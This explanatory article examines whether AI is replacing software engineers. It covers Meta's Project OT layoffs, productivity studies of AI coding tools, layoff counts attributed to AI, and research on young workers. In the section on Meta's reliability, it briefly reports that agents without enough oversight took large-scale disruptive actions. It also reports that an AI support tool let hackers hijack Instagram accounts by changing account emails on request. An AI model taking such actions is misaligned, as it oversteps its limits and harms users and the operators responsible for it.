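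By October 2025, an internal "AI-Native Playbook" encouraged other teams to copy the pods. Teams of 10 to 20 specialists would give way to groups of three to five people, all with the title "builder". One unit head would oversee 30 to 50 of them, and several layers of middle management would disappear. At least 11 units had adopted some version of this by June 2026.

In January 2026 Zuckerberg and his senior executives met at his compound in Hawaii and drew up a much more drastic plan for the company. AI agents would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and small, "talent-dense" groups would supervise the agents. In planning exercises, executives explored shrinking many teams by as much as 60%. Meta would offer some of the affected employees roles in new units and lay off others. One human-resources executive projected that the layoffs would be at least as large as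 those of 2022 and 2023, when Meta cut about a quarter of its staff.

Meta planned two waves of layoffs, in May and November 2026. It would also close open jobs and push out people it considered poor performers. Orosz, in *The Pulse* (2026), suspects that the company meant to lay off 30–40% of its employees in total, but this is a guess.

Meta confirmed that Project OT existed and that its most drastic scenarios involved cutting some teams by up to 60%. It described the project as a year-long effort to cut costs, redesign teams and move people to priorities such as producing training data. It told Reuters that the scenarios had always included moving staff to other work instead of laying them off, and that it had never intended to cut 60% of its whole workforce. It added that "it was never assumed" that every scenario would go ahead.

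This is a fair point, since large companies make many plans they never carry out. But by May, Project OT was more than a set of scenarios. The first wave took place on schedule, and Meta had to call off its preparations for the second.

Meta had also said much less about AI in public than its executives said privately. When Reuters reported in March that the company might lay off 20% or more of its staff, Meta dismissed the report as "speculative", although planning had begun in January. Internally, executives told senior managers to prepare their teams for roles that would "evolve" because of AI. Meta was playing down AI's part in its layoffs, which is the opposite of AI washing, where a company exaggerates it.

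### More code but few extra features

While Meta was preparing the layoffs, its own figures gave reason to doubt the agents. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, wrote in an internal post that code changes to the company's platforms and infrastructure had risen by 220% in a year. New or improved features that reached users rose by only 36%.

A manager deciding how many engineers to keep would get very different answers from these two figures. If each engineer makes 3.2 times as many code changes, 31% of them can make as many as before, which would seem to allow a 69% cut. If each delivers 1.36 times as many features, the company still needs 74% of them and can cut only about a quarter. After a 60% cut, each remaining engineer would have to produce 2.5 times as much for the team to do the same work. Meta's executives may not have reasoned this way, but counting code changes could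 easily have made such a cut look safe.

The comparison is rough, because the two figures cover different kinds of work and a new feature may be important or trivial. Meta also had about 6% more employees at the end of 2025 than a year earlier, so features per person probably rose by somewhat less than 36%. That would still be a substantial gain, and a company needs only an 11% gain per person to make up for losing a tenth of its staff.

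Product teams lost far more than a tenth of their staff, however, because Meta also moved engineers to AI work. TechSpot reported that some engineering units had shrunk by as much as 30% by the end of May. Orosz puts the losses at 30–40% in some teams, which struggled to keep up with their work. They had lost engineers who understood particular systems, and AI could not easily supply that knowledge.

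Meta's systems also became less reliable. Major technical and security incidents rose by 40% from the previous year, and the time employees spent dealing with them rose by 70%. Infrastructure teams had expected this. An internal post in March warned of "reliability warning signs" linked to the growing volume of AI-generated code. Another, in April, complained that agents without enough oversight were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". Meta declined to comment on the figures.

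In June, hackers took over prominent Instagram accounts, including a dormant one that had belonged to the Obama White House, by exploiting an AI customer support tool. According to Orosz, they only had to ask it to replace the email address on the account. Meta had evidently let the tool make changes it could not make safely, a separate problem from whether it could answer customers' questions, even though customer support is supposed to be one of the easier kinds of work to hand to AI.

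### Why Zuckerberg cancelled the November cuts

On the night of 19 May, Zuckerberg met senior executives and halted planning for the November wave of layoffs. The layoffs of 10% of the workforce went ahead the next day. He then wrote to the remaining staff that he did "not expect other company-wide layoffs this year".

Reuters could not establish why Zuckerberg changed his mind. The agents' results may be one reason. In July he told a staff meeting that agent technology had not "accelerated" as fast as he had anticipated. If he already thought so in May, he had good reason not to plan further layoffs that depended on the agents.

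He also faced opposition from employees, who had learned that Meta was installing software on their computers in the United States to record keystrokes and mouse movements so that AI agents could learn from them. Many concluded that they were training their own replacements. They filled internal forums with complaints, some confronted Bosworth directly, and efforts to organise a union gained support. In Meta's half-yearly survey, the share of favourable responses fell from 74% to 55%. Investors were also questioning what the company was getting for its AI spending.

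If Zuckerberg cancelled the November layoffs mainly because of the revolt, the decision is weak evidence of whether AI could have done the work. But it suggests that the planners underestimated a problem with the layoffs. Meta needed its engineers to teach the agents, and engineers who expect to lose their jobs to an agent have little reason to teach it well.

The same doubts about agents did not stop the May layoffs, perhaps because Meta had announced them four weeks earlier and could no longer reverse them easily. Money may also have been a bigger reason for the May round. A smaller payroll helps fund data centres whether or not AI can do the work, but a second, possibly larger round would have left Meta dependent on agents that were not ready.

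### Admitting mistakes and restoring managers

In June, Zuckerberg told employees in a memo that some of the dramatic changes were probably mistakes but that Meta could correct them, according to Reuters' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Made 'Mistakes' in AI Workforce Shift* (2026). Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg admits Meta has 'made mistakes'* that the overhaul would eventually affect about 20% of staff.

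Meta had begun to reverse some of the changes. It paused the tracking programme and let some of the engineers it had moved to AI work return to their old teams. In Britain, where employers must notify staff before mass layoffs, Meta withdrew many of the notices a few weeks after sending them, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. By then those employees had started looking for other jobs. Meta also began offering large share grants, for the first time, to senior engineers who were leaving for Google, Anthropic or OpenAI. All of this reduces what the layoffs saved, though it is unclear by how much.

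In September, Meta began asking some staff in its new Applied AI division whether they wanted to become managers again, Tronco reported, citing Business Insider. The moves were voluntary and confined to one division, so Meta was far from restoring its old structure. But one of the main promises of the AI-native plan was that small teams with good tools would need far fewer managers. An employee whom Meta had put in charge of a pod had already complained internally of having no manager training and no access to managers' tools. AI might help teams track their work, but someone still has to judge performance and settle disagreements.

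In July, 26 employees sued Meta, alleging that it used AI systems and data on employees' activity in a way that disproportionately selected people on medical, parental or family leave for layoffs. Meta has said that people, not AI, decide performance ratings and promotions. Even if true, the allegation would not show whether AI could do the jobs of those dismissed.

### What the documents mean for the three positions

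The evidence suggests that the company made the May layoffs partly because executives expected agents to take over much of the work, and partly to free up money for AI. Gale told staff that the savings would help pay for other investments. Nobody outside the company can say how many of the 8,000 jobs were cut for each reason, and many were probably cut for both. There is little sign that AI replaced workers on a large scale, given the agents' results and the trouble that the smaller teams had coping.

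Project OT weakens the view that AI is only an excuse. A company looking for a flattering story to tell investors does not need a secret plan, and Meta tried to keep this one quiet. Meta did list cost-cutting first when it described the project, so the executives may have wanted savings and persuaded themselves that AI would make them painless. But Meta was already testing pods and circulating its playbook in 2025, before executives drew up the plan for layoffs in January, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

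However, those tests could not show that the plan would work. The five pods had three or four people each, at most 20 employees in total, and they were building prototypes, which have no users to lose and no old code to maintain. To find out whether a team could manage with 60% fewer people, Meta would have had to let a much smaller team run an existing product for several months. The executives may well have believed in the plan, but they scheduled layoffs before they had that kind of evidence.

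This supports Hassabis's complaint that companies replacing engineers misunderstand what is coming. Zuckerberg came close to conceding the point in July, when he admitted that agents had progressed more slowly than he expected. Hassabis's complaint about imagination fits Meta less well. Its executives had imagined a very different company, but the agents could not yet run it. Archibong had wanted to explore more ideas, and the company found other work for 7,000 people, although some of the engineers who had to make training data found the work repetitive.

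They may also have been right about where AI was heading but wrong about how soon it would get there. Zuckerberg told staff in July that he expected the agents to improve within three to six months, or by January 2027 at the latest. His promise of no more company-wide layoffs covers only 2026.

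## How much more productive AI has made software engineers

Hassabis, Dorsey and the planners at Meta all believed that AI makes engineers much more productive, but they disagreed about what a company should do with the gain. Both answers depend on the size of the gain. If engineers became three times as productive, as Hassabis supposed, a company could do the same work with a third of them, but if they became only 1.5 times as productive, it would need two thirds.

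AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR, which tests AI systems, estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time a person would need, for a model to succeed at it half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives about four minutes for the best Claude model of March 2024, 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later, and at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure, for Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September the company's agents could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But an engineer still has to choose the tasks, check the results and deal with the failures, so the productivity gain over a whole week is much harder to measure.

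### Ways to measure an engineer's output

Time per task is the simplest measure, but it can mislead because people choose different tasks once they have AI. Suppose an engineer uses AI to build a dashboard in one hour that would have taken ten hours by hand. The engineer has worked ten times as fast, but if the dashboard is worth only two hours of the engineer's time, nobody would have built it by hand, and the engineer has produced only twice the value of an ordinary hour's work.

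Companies more often count merged code changes. A programmer usually submits a change as a "pull request", which colleagues check before merging it into the product, so the company has a record of each one. But a pull request may change one line or a thousand, and an engineer under pressure can split one change into two. Counting lines of code is worse, because AI can easily write 500 lines where 100 would do.

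The number of features that reach users is closer to what a company wants than the amount of code is, although some features matter much more than others. It can also grow much more slowly, as it did at Meta.

Revenue per engineer includes only work that customers or advertisers pay for, but it also rises when a company increases its prices, or when it lays off engineers and keeps selling what they built.

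### The limit set by work other than coding

Suppose an engineer's 40-hour week consists of 16 hours of coding, 4 hours of reviewing colleagues' code and 20 hours of planning, meetings and other work. If AI makes coding four times as fast, the coding takes 4 hours and the week's work takes 28, so the engineer is about 1.4 times as productive (40/28). Even if coding took no time, the engineer would be only about 1.7 times as productive, because the rest of the work would still take 24 hours.

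Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a share s of the work becomes k times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes 1/(1 − s + s/k) times faster.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | Overall gain if that part is four times faster | Overall gain if that part takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1.09 times | 1.12 times |
| 40% | 1.43 times | 1.67 times |
| 70% | 2.11 times | 3.33 times |
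| 90% | 3.08 times | 10 times |

So a fourfold gain in one part of the job triples an engineer's output only if that part is nearly 90% of the job. The 11% in the table comes from Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*, which cites data on 250,000 developers showing that the median one codes for 52 minutes a day. This probably leaves out much of the time developers spend reading code and tracing faults. AI helps with those too, so 11% is likely too low.

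The time spent on other work may also change. If the extra code doubles review time from 4 hours to 8, the work in the example week takes 32 hours and the gain falls to 1.25 times. For output to triple, AI would have to cut the 24 hours of other work to about 9. This may be possible, since agents already review code and investigate faults, but Anthropic writes that human review has become a new bottleneck as its staff produce more code.

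### METR's trials

The best-known trial found that AI slowed engineers down. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers complete 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether to allow AI. The developers took 19% longer with AI, though they had expected it to save 24% of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20%.

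This result is now historical. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and the newer of the two could manage tasks of about an hour and a half. They also knew their projects unusually well, which left AI less to contribute. Other early trials found gains. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which developers finished a small JavaScript task 55.8% faster, and three field experiments in which 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company completed 26% more tasks. Becker and colleagues' trial is still a warning about self-reports, because the developers misjudged AI's effect by about 40 percentage points.

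METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first, and more than 800 tasks. In February METR (2026) reported that AI had reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both estimates were uncertain enough that AI might have made no difference. If the 18% estimate is right, AI made the returning developers about 1.2 times as fast. Hassabis's supposition would require a reduction of 67% to 75%.

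METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

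Withholding a few tasks can greatly distort the result. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 5 hours by hand and 4.5 hours with AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. If the developer submits only the nine, the measured time saving is 10%, when the saving over all ten is about 35%.

Agents also make time harder to record, because a developer may work on something else while an agent runs. METR is considering shorter trials with better pay, and trials that assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. But people who now depend on AI may be even less willing to join a trial that could bar them from using it at all.

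In a survey from February to April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, how much AI had changed their work. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast, which matches Hassabis's lower figure. The median estimates for the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR asked the question. METR suspects that people were using AI for extra tasks that were quick but not very valuable, like the dashboard.

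Even the lower answers may be too high. METR heard back from only about 2% of the people it emailed, and enthusiasts were perhaps more likely to respond. METR's own staff, who knew how badly developers had misjudged their own productivity in 2025, reported smaller gains than any other group.

### Studies inside companies

Researchers can avoid asking anyone to give up AI by studying companies whose engineers adopted it at different times. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a medium-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer gave engineers a year to double the number of pull requests they merged.

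They reached the target in the tenth month. The average developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To separate AI's effect from other changes at the company, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose use of AI had not changed. Their main estimate is a 46% gain. Two other methods gave gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, though He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows as people use AI more.

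Some engineers may well have reached Hassabis's figure. The quarter of engineers who used AI most submitted about three times as many pull requests as before, while average users gained 5–26% and light users gained nothing. But light users might not be able to triple their output by using AI more, because productive people may find more uses for it. AI also helped much more with newer code, with output rising by 44% in projects started since 2022 and by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones, so a company with a lot of old software should probably expect a smaller gain.

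The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose, so the developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. Each reviewer had to handle twice as many pull requests. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and more of those reviews were approvals without a comment. The company did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, but that may not rule out slower damage, such as code that nobody on the team understands.

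The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. It was unusually favourable to AI use, with no limit on its engineers' spending on the tools, so He and colleagues regard the gain as an upper bound for the industry.

In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Microsoft researchers Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) found a smaller gain among tens of thousands of engineers. They studied those who began using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in January 2026. They estimated how many pull requests these adopters would have merged without the agents, using the adopters' earlier output and the output of colleagues who never used either tool. The adopters merged 24% more than estimated, with a 95% interval of 14.5% to 33.7%, and the gain did not clearly fade over four months. These engineers already had AI in their code editors, so the 24% is only the additional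 effect of the newer agents.

In weeks when they used the agents on five or more days, engineers merged 50% more pull requests than in weeks when they did not use them. They may just have had more coding to do in some of those weeks. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026) held coding time constant in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, which covered 16,223 Microsoft engineers over 43 weeks. They found 40.5% more pull requests in each engineer's weeks of heaviest Copilot use than in weeks without it. Even if the two heavy-use gains were completely separate, multiplying them would give only about 2.1 times as many pull requests.

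Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that their employer, Microsoft, sells AI coding tools and owns GitHub. They found that Copilot CLI raised output by about twice as much as Claude Code, which favors Microsoft, though the engineers may have used the two tools for different work. But Microsoft has little reason to understate what these tools do, so it is significant that the study's overall estimate is far below a threefold gain.

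Pull requests may exaggerate the benefit, mainly because quality seems to have fallen. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. Individuals were still producing more in May 2026, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than output. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* reports that the success rate of software builds, which automatically assemble and test new code, fell to 70.8%, the lowest in five years.

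The data in He and colleagues' study and the Microsoft rollout study end in April 2026. Engineers have had better models since, but better models do not necessarily bring larger gains. He and colleagues found no sign that AI users pulled further ahead of non-users after any of three major model releases. They could not rule out a larger gap, because by the last release only 36 developers at the company were still working without AI.

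### What AI companies report about their own engineers

AI laboratories publish much bigger numbers. In April 2026 Sundar Pichai said that AI generated 75% of Google's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). That percentage doesn't measure how much more code Google was producing. The total had quadrupled if engineers still wrote as much by hand as before AI, but it could also have stayed the same, with engineers writing a quarter of what they used to. Fraga (2026) reported in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* that by October Pichai thought the percentage had lost its relevance, and Google was tracking productivity and quality instead.

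Pichai also said, as quoted in Inshorts' *75% of Google's new code is AI-generated*, that agents and engineers had finished a complex code migration six times faster than engineers alone could have a year earlier. This is one project that Google chose to talk about, and migrations tend to involve repetitive changes, which suit AI agents well.

Anthropic's results depend heavily on the measure. In January 2026, its *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics* reported 67% more merged pull requests per engineer per day. By the second quarter, its typical engineer was merging eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. The two figures cover different periods, but they differ so much that lines of code probably grew much faster than finished work.

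In March 2026 Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they could without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. This is the best support for Hassabis's supposition, because the estimate excludes extra tasks like the dashboard. In an earlier survey, Anthropic staff had reported a 50% gain. But these figures are self-reported, and Anthropic expects the true figure for March to be somewhat lower. The respondents also work for a company that sells the product, and they had early access to a model that most engineers elsewhere could not use.

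OpenAI mostly publishes figures on usage. Its president said AI writes 80% of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code*. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. This figure measures how long the agents ran, including failed runs, so it isn't directly comparable to Hassabis's. People had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI warns that research as a whole probably won't speed up by as much as these figures.

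Epoch AI, an outside research group that studies trends in AI, has estimated how much work OpenAI's engineers produce. It adapted a method from METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), which uses an AI model to judge how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same results by hand. Epoch AI applied the method to 41 main contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the second quarter of 2025, they merged work that would have taken at least 24 hours by hand on 2% of the days they contributed. A year later, they did so on 8% of those days.

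Twenty-four hours is three ordinary working days, so these engineers reached Hassabis's lower figure on about one day in twelve. On three quarters of the days, they merged less than 12 hours' worth of work. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time AI saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. But the estimates leave out anything the engineers did that day outside this project.

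The evidence makes a threefold gain believable for some heavy users and perhaps for some teams at AI laboratories. For engineers in general, the company studies suggest roughly 1.2 to 1.5 times as many code changes, at least up to April 2026, and useful output may have grown by less.

### Why the gain hardly shows in national figures

Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, is growing at an ordinary pace in the United States. It grew 2.4% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 2.2% a year since 1947. The 2.4% figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (8 December 2026), which raised the first estimate, published in the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026).

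A moderate gain among software engineers would be hard to detect in these figures. The country's 2.5 million developers are about 1.6% of its workers. If each produces twice as much value as the average worker, they account for roughly 3% of output. If they became 1.46 times as productive over two years, that would add about 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth. That is a lot for one occupation, but growth often varies by more than that from year to year for other reasons.

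If every developer's useful output had tripled within a year, that alone would have raised national output by about 6%, more than twice the productivity growth that the bureau recorded from all causes. So the national figures are evidence against a sudden threefold gain across the whole occupation, though not against one at Google or Anthropic.

Some of the gain may also go unrecorded. Nobody buys the software that a company writes for its own use, so statisticians largely value it by what it cost to make. If a bank's engineers build twice as many internal tools for the same pay, measured output may barely change until the tools help the bank's other staff get more done.

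Productivity has grown 2.3% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% a year over the previous 12 years. But the later period began about three years before ChatGPT came out and includes the pandemic, so the average can't show how much AI contributed.

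## What layoff counts and employment data show

If AI is replacing workers, layoff announcements might show it before productivity figures do, because a gain in output can take years to measure. Most news reports use the monthly count of job cuts by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which has tracked AI as a separate reason for cuts since 2023.

### How Challenger counts job cuts

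Each month the firm adds up the job cuts that US employers have announced, using company statements and the notices employers file with state labour departments. It sorts the cuts by industry, state and the employer's stated reason. CME Group (2025), which runs futures exchanges, notes that an announced cut may be a layoff, a closed vacancy or a dropped hiring plan. Meta's April announcement could therefore count as 8,000 cuts, or as 14,000 if the open jobs it closed are included. Some announced cuts happen immediately, some happen later and some never happen.

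Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) points out that the firm records employers' reasons without verifying them. AI washing therefore raises its count of job cuts attributed to AI. Employers lower the count when they leave out AI as a reason, as some of the companies that left the automation box blank on New York's layoff notices may have done.

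Layoffs with several causes are even harder to classify, because the firm's totals appear to list each layoff under a single reason. A hypothetical travel agency that cut 100 jobs because of debt and 50 because of AI would add 150 to the AI count if it emphasized AI, and nothing if it emphasized debt.

### Why AI-attributed cuts rose while the total fell

Employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026, 6% more than a year earlier. They named AI as a reason for 20,992 of them, or 28%. Over the first 11 months of the year, employers attributed 160% more job cuts to AI than in the same months of 2025, while total announced cuts fell 41%.

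| Announced cuts, January to November | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributed to AI | 54,694 | 142,393 | +160% |
| All other reasons | 1,116,127 | 550,117 | −51% |
| Total | 1,170,821 | 692,510 | −41% |

The total fell despite a steep rise in cuts attributed to AI, because these made up under 5% of the cuts in 2025 and the other cuts fell by much more. Much of the drop came from the federal government. In its *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026), the firm attributed 293,753 of the cuts in 2025 to DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting programme. Without those, the total would have fallen by about 21% instead of 41%. Cuts in retail and warehousing also each fell by 77%, according to Blumenfeld.

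The fall in total job cuts is poor evidence that AI is harmless. It also makes AI's share look more dramatic. AI accounted for 142,393 cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, which was 21% of that period's total but would have been only 12% of the 2025 total.

### The jump in November

Employers attributed an average of about 16,100 cuts a month to AI from January to July and 2,900 a month from August to October, including 1,265 in October. The count then reached nearly 21,000 in November. Andy Challenger of the outplacement firm said AI was "back in a big way in November after three quiet months". The count moves this much because a few large employers can account for most of a month's total, not because AI systems got worse and then better.

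Procter & Gamble probably accounts for most of the job cuts that Challenger attributed to AI in November. Challenger seems to have counted about 15,600 cuts from the company's worldwide plan for 2030 in that one month, and Human Resources Director reports that the company named AI among its reasons. If Challenger put all of those cuts under AI, they make up roughly three quarters of the month's AI total, and other employers attributed only about 5,400 cuts to AI. The November total is therefore a bad guide to how many Americans lost their jobs to AI that month.

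The spread beyond technology companies is still new. Technology companies announced only 6,949 of November's cuts, 44% fewer than a year earlier, although they still lead all industries for the year with 178,450. The insurer Allstate cited AI as a factor in its reductions. Sellers (2026) reports in *Payrolls stall in November as insurers cut jobs* that the insurance industry had lost jobs for 13 months in a row. Employment figures are firmer evidence than announcements because they count jobs already lost, but they don't show why those jobs were lost.

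Even if AI had caused every job cut attributed to it in 2026, those cuts would equal less than 0.1% of American jobs. Employers in the United States lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month, mostly without news coverage. New claims for unemployment benefits fell to 181,000 in the week before the November count came out, the lowest since 1969, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026). Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) quotes Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market research firm Lightcast, as saying of the idea that AI was replacing workers en masse, "we are not seeing that in the labor data".

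Hiring looked weaker than these layoff figures suggest. Blake (2026) reports in *List of companies laying off employees in December* that the unemployment rate was 4.1% in October. But Sellers reports that job growth in November fell 92,000 short of forecasts, and the government sharply reduced its earlier figures. Employers did announce 36% more planned hiring in 2026 than in 2025, though about 72% of it was for seasonal jobs.

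Companies that use AI to avoid hiring would hardly affect the layoff figures. A company that cuts its graduate recruitment from 20 a year to 12 lays nobody off and usually has nothing to announce. The eight graduates it would have hired generally can't claim unemployment benefits either, if they have never had a job. To detect the drop in hiring, researchers need data on who is working, whatever employers say about AI.

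### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known study of this kind, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), uses payroll records from ADP, which processes pay for many American employers. It tracks employment by age and occupation, starting before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The three economists suspected that AI would affect young workers first.

They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning roughly how much of the work a language model could speed up. Software development and customer service rank high, and jobs such as nursing aide rank low. They divided the ranked occupations into five groups, then compared employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed groups at the same company in the same month. They repeated this for older age groups.

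The first version, in August 2025, put the relative decline for young workers at 13%. Revisions raised it to 16% that autumn and 19% in August 2026. Employment for older workers in the same occupations was fairly stable or still growing, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. The original study also found that the decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, rather than to learn or improve their own work.

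A relative decline of 19% measures how employment in jobs exposed to AI changed compared with less exposed jobs, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. For example, a hospital group might employ 100 people aged 22 to 25 as nursing aides and another 100 in more exposed jobs, as programmers and billing clerks. If the number of aides stays at 100 and the number of programmers and clerks falls to 81, the relative decline is 19%. It is also 19% if the number of aides grows to 120 and the number of programmers and clerks falls to 97, a loss of only three jobs.

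The effect on the whole economy would be small in either case. If people aged 22 to 25 make up 8% of workers, and a fifth of them are in the most exposed jobs, a 19% shortfall in those jobs amounts to 0.3% of all workers. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors reported the wider gap in an August summary whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement* (2026). Their result is compatible with low unemployment and few layoffs.

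### Whether the decline began before ChatGPT

In his May interview with Platformer, Manyika said the timing didn't fit AI as the main cause. He recalled that the sharp declines in the study, which he thought was the Canaries paper, began around October 2022. ChatGPT came out the following month, and companies did not really adopt it until 2023. He attributed most of the decline to monetary conditions and the after-effects of the pandemic, and said "a tiny sliver" might be due to AI.

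Other data support him on the start date. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) uses American unemployment insurance records to estimate unemployment risk by occupation, and finds that the risk began rising in exposed occupations in early 2022. LinkedIn profiles show that people who graduated in 2021 or later were already less likely than earlier graduates to start in an exposed job. After ChatGPT came out, graduates found work faster and earned more in their first jobs if their courses had covered more of the skills that language models have. One would expect the opposite if AI had simply made those skills worthless.

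Interest rates are an alternative explanation, since the Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022. Programmers and other workers exposed to AI are common in businesses that depend on low interest rates to fund projects. A tax change also required American companies, from 2022, to spread the deduction for software development over five years, with only a tenth of the cost deductible in the first. A start-up that took in $1 million and spent all of it on engineers would have had a taxable profit of $900,000 and owed $189,000 in federal tax, with no money left to pay it.

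A general hiring slowdown can also make it look as if employers are singling out young workers, as *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) discusses in its review of this research. Suppose a company has ten employees of each age from 22 to 25 and stops hiring for a year. Nobody leaves, but the ten 25-year-olds turn 26. The company now has 25% fewer employees aged 22 to 25 and ten more in the next age group, although it never decided to favour experienced workers.

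Brynjolfsson and his co-authors have a good reply to much of this. They compare workers within one company in the same month, so higher interest rates don't affect their estimate if the company cuts hiring equally across all jobs. A hiring freeze would produce the gap only if it hit exposed jobs harder than other jobs. They still found the gap when they left out technology companies and computer occupations, where the tax change and overhiring mattered most. Their follow-up article, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, reports that the decline became clear only in 2024 in the comparison within companies. On this account, the fall that Manyika noticed in late 2022 was mostly due to something else, and AI's effect came later.

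This reply isn't conclusive, because higher interest rates might lead a company to stop hiring analysts while it keeps hiring cleaners. But the alternative explanations have weakened. Congress restored the full tax deduction for American software development in July 2025, and the pandemic hiring boom ended about four years ago, yet the gap grew from 13% to 19% between the first version and the latest. Manyika is probably right that AI did not start the decline, but by 2026 AI was a more plausible reason for the decline to continue than it had been in 2022.

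### Studies that find little or no effect

In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, measured how quickly the mix of occupations across the whole labour market had changed since ChatGPT came out. They compared this with the years after computers and the internet arrived in workplaces. By the summer of 2025 the mix had changed only slightly faster than in the internet's early years, and part of that change had begun before ChatGPT. The share of workers in occupations highly exposed to AI had barely moved.

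This is good evidence against a sudden upheaval, at least up to 2025, but it could easily miss what Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found. If a bank hires two fewer junior programmers and two more senior ones, the number of programmers stays the same. The Yale researchers looked at recent graduates separately, but samples of young people in particular occupations are small. The most capable agents also arrived after the Yale data ended.

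A newer study, *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), uses results up to September 2026 from the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of households. It compares the change in young workers' employment in highly exposed jobs with the change in other jobs, then subtracts the corresponding difference for older workers. The gap is about 12%, but the number of young people in exposed jobs has hardly changed.

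Both can be true because the result also depends on three other groups. Suppose employment among young people is flat in exposed jobs and rises by 8% in other jobs, while employment among older people rises by 6% in exposed jobs and 1% in others. Young people in exposed jobs have then fallen about 7% behind other young people, and older people in exposed jobs have moved about 5% ahead of other older people. Together these differences make a gap of about 12%, even though the number of young people employed in exposed jobs has not fallen.

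The study also tests how easily such a gap could arise by chance. When it reassigns the exposure labels among occupations in the same broad sector, gaps of that size are not unusual. The survey shows a gap in the same direction as the payroll data, but the survey alone cannot rule out that young people's employment simply varies a lot between occupations.

A survey of companies shows an even smaller effect. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80% said AI had not affected employment at their company over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three. The survey may miss small reductions, because an executive would surely remember a mass layoff but may never hear that a department head decided not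 to replace an assistant.

### Hiring at companies that adopt AI

Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) tried to detect such decisions in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*. They used résumés and job advertisements covering about 62 million workers at 285,000 American companies, and counted a company as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to junior employment at other companies, while senior employment kept rising. The relative fall came mainly from adopters hiring fewer juniors, not from dismissing more of them.

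Walker's research at Goldman Sachs also suggests this, since he found that companies discussing AI in connection with their workforce cut job openings more than others did. Fortune described these as pre-emptive cuts in new roles. Companies don't have to announce such cuts, and can reverse them much more easily than layoffs if AI turns out worse than expected.

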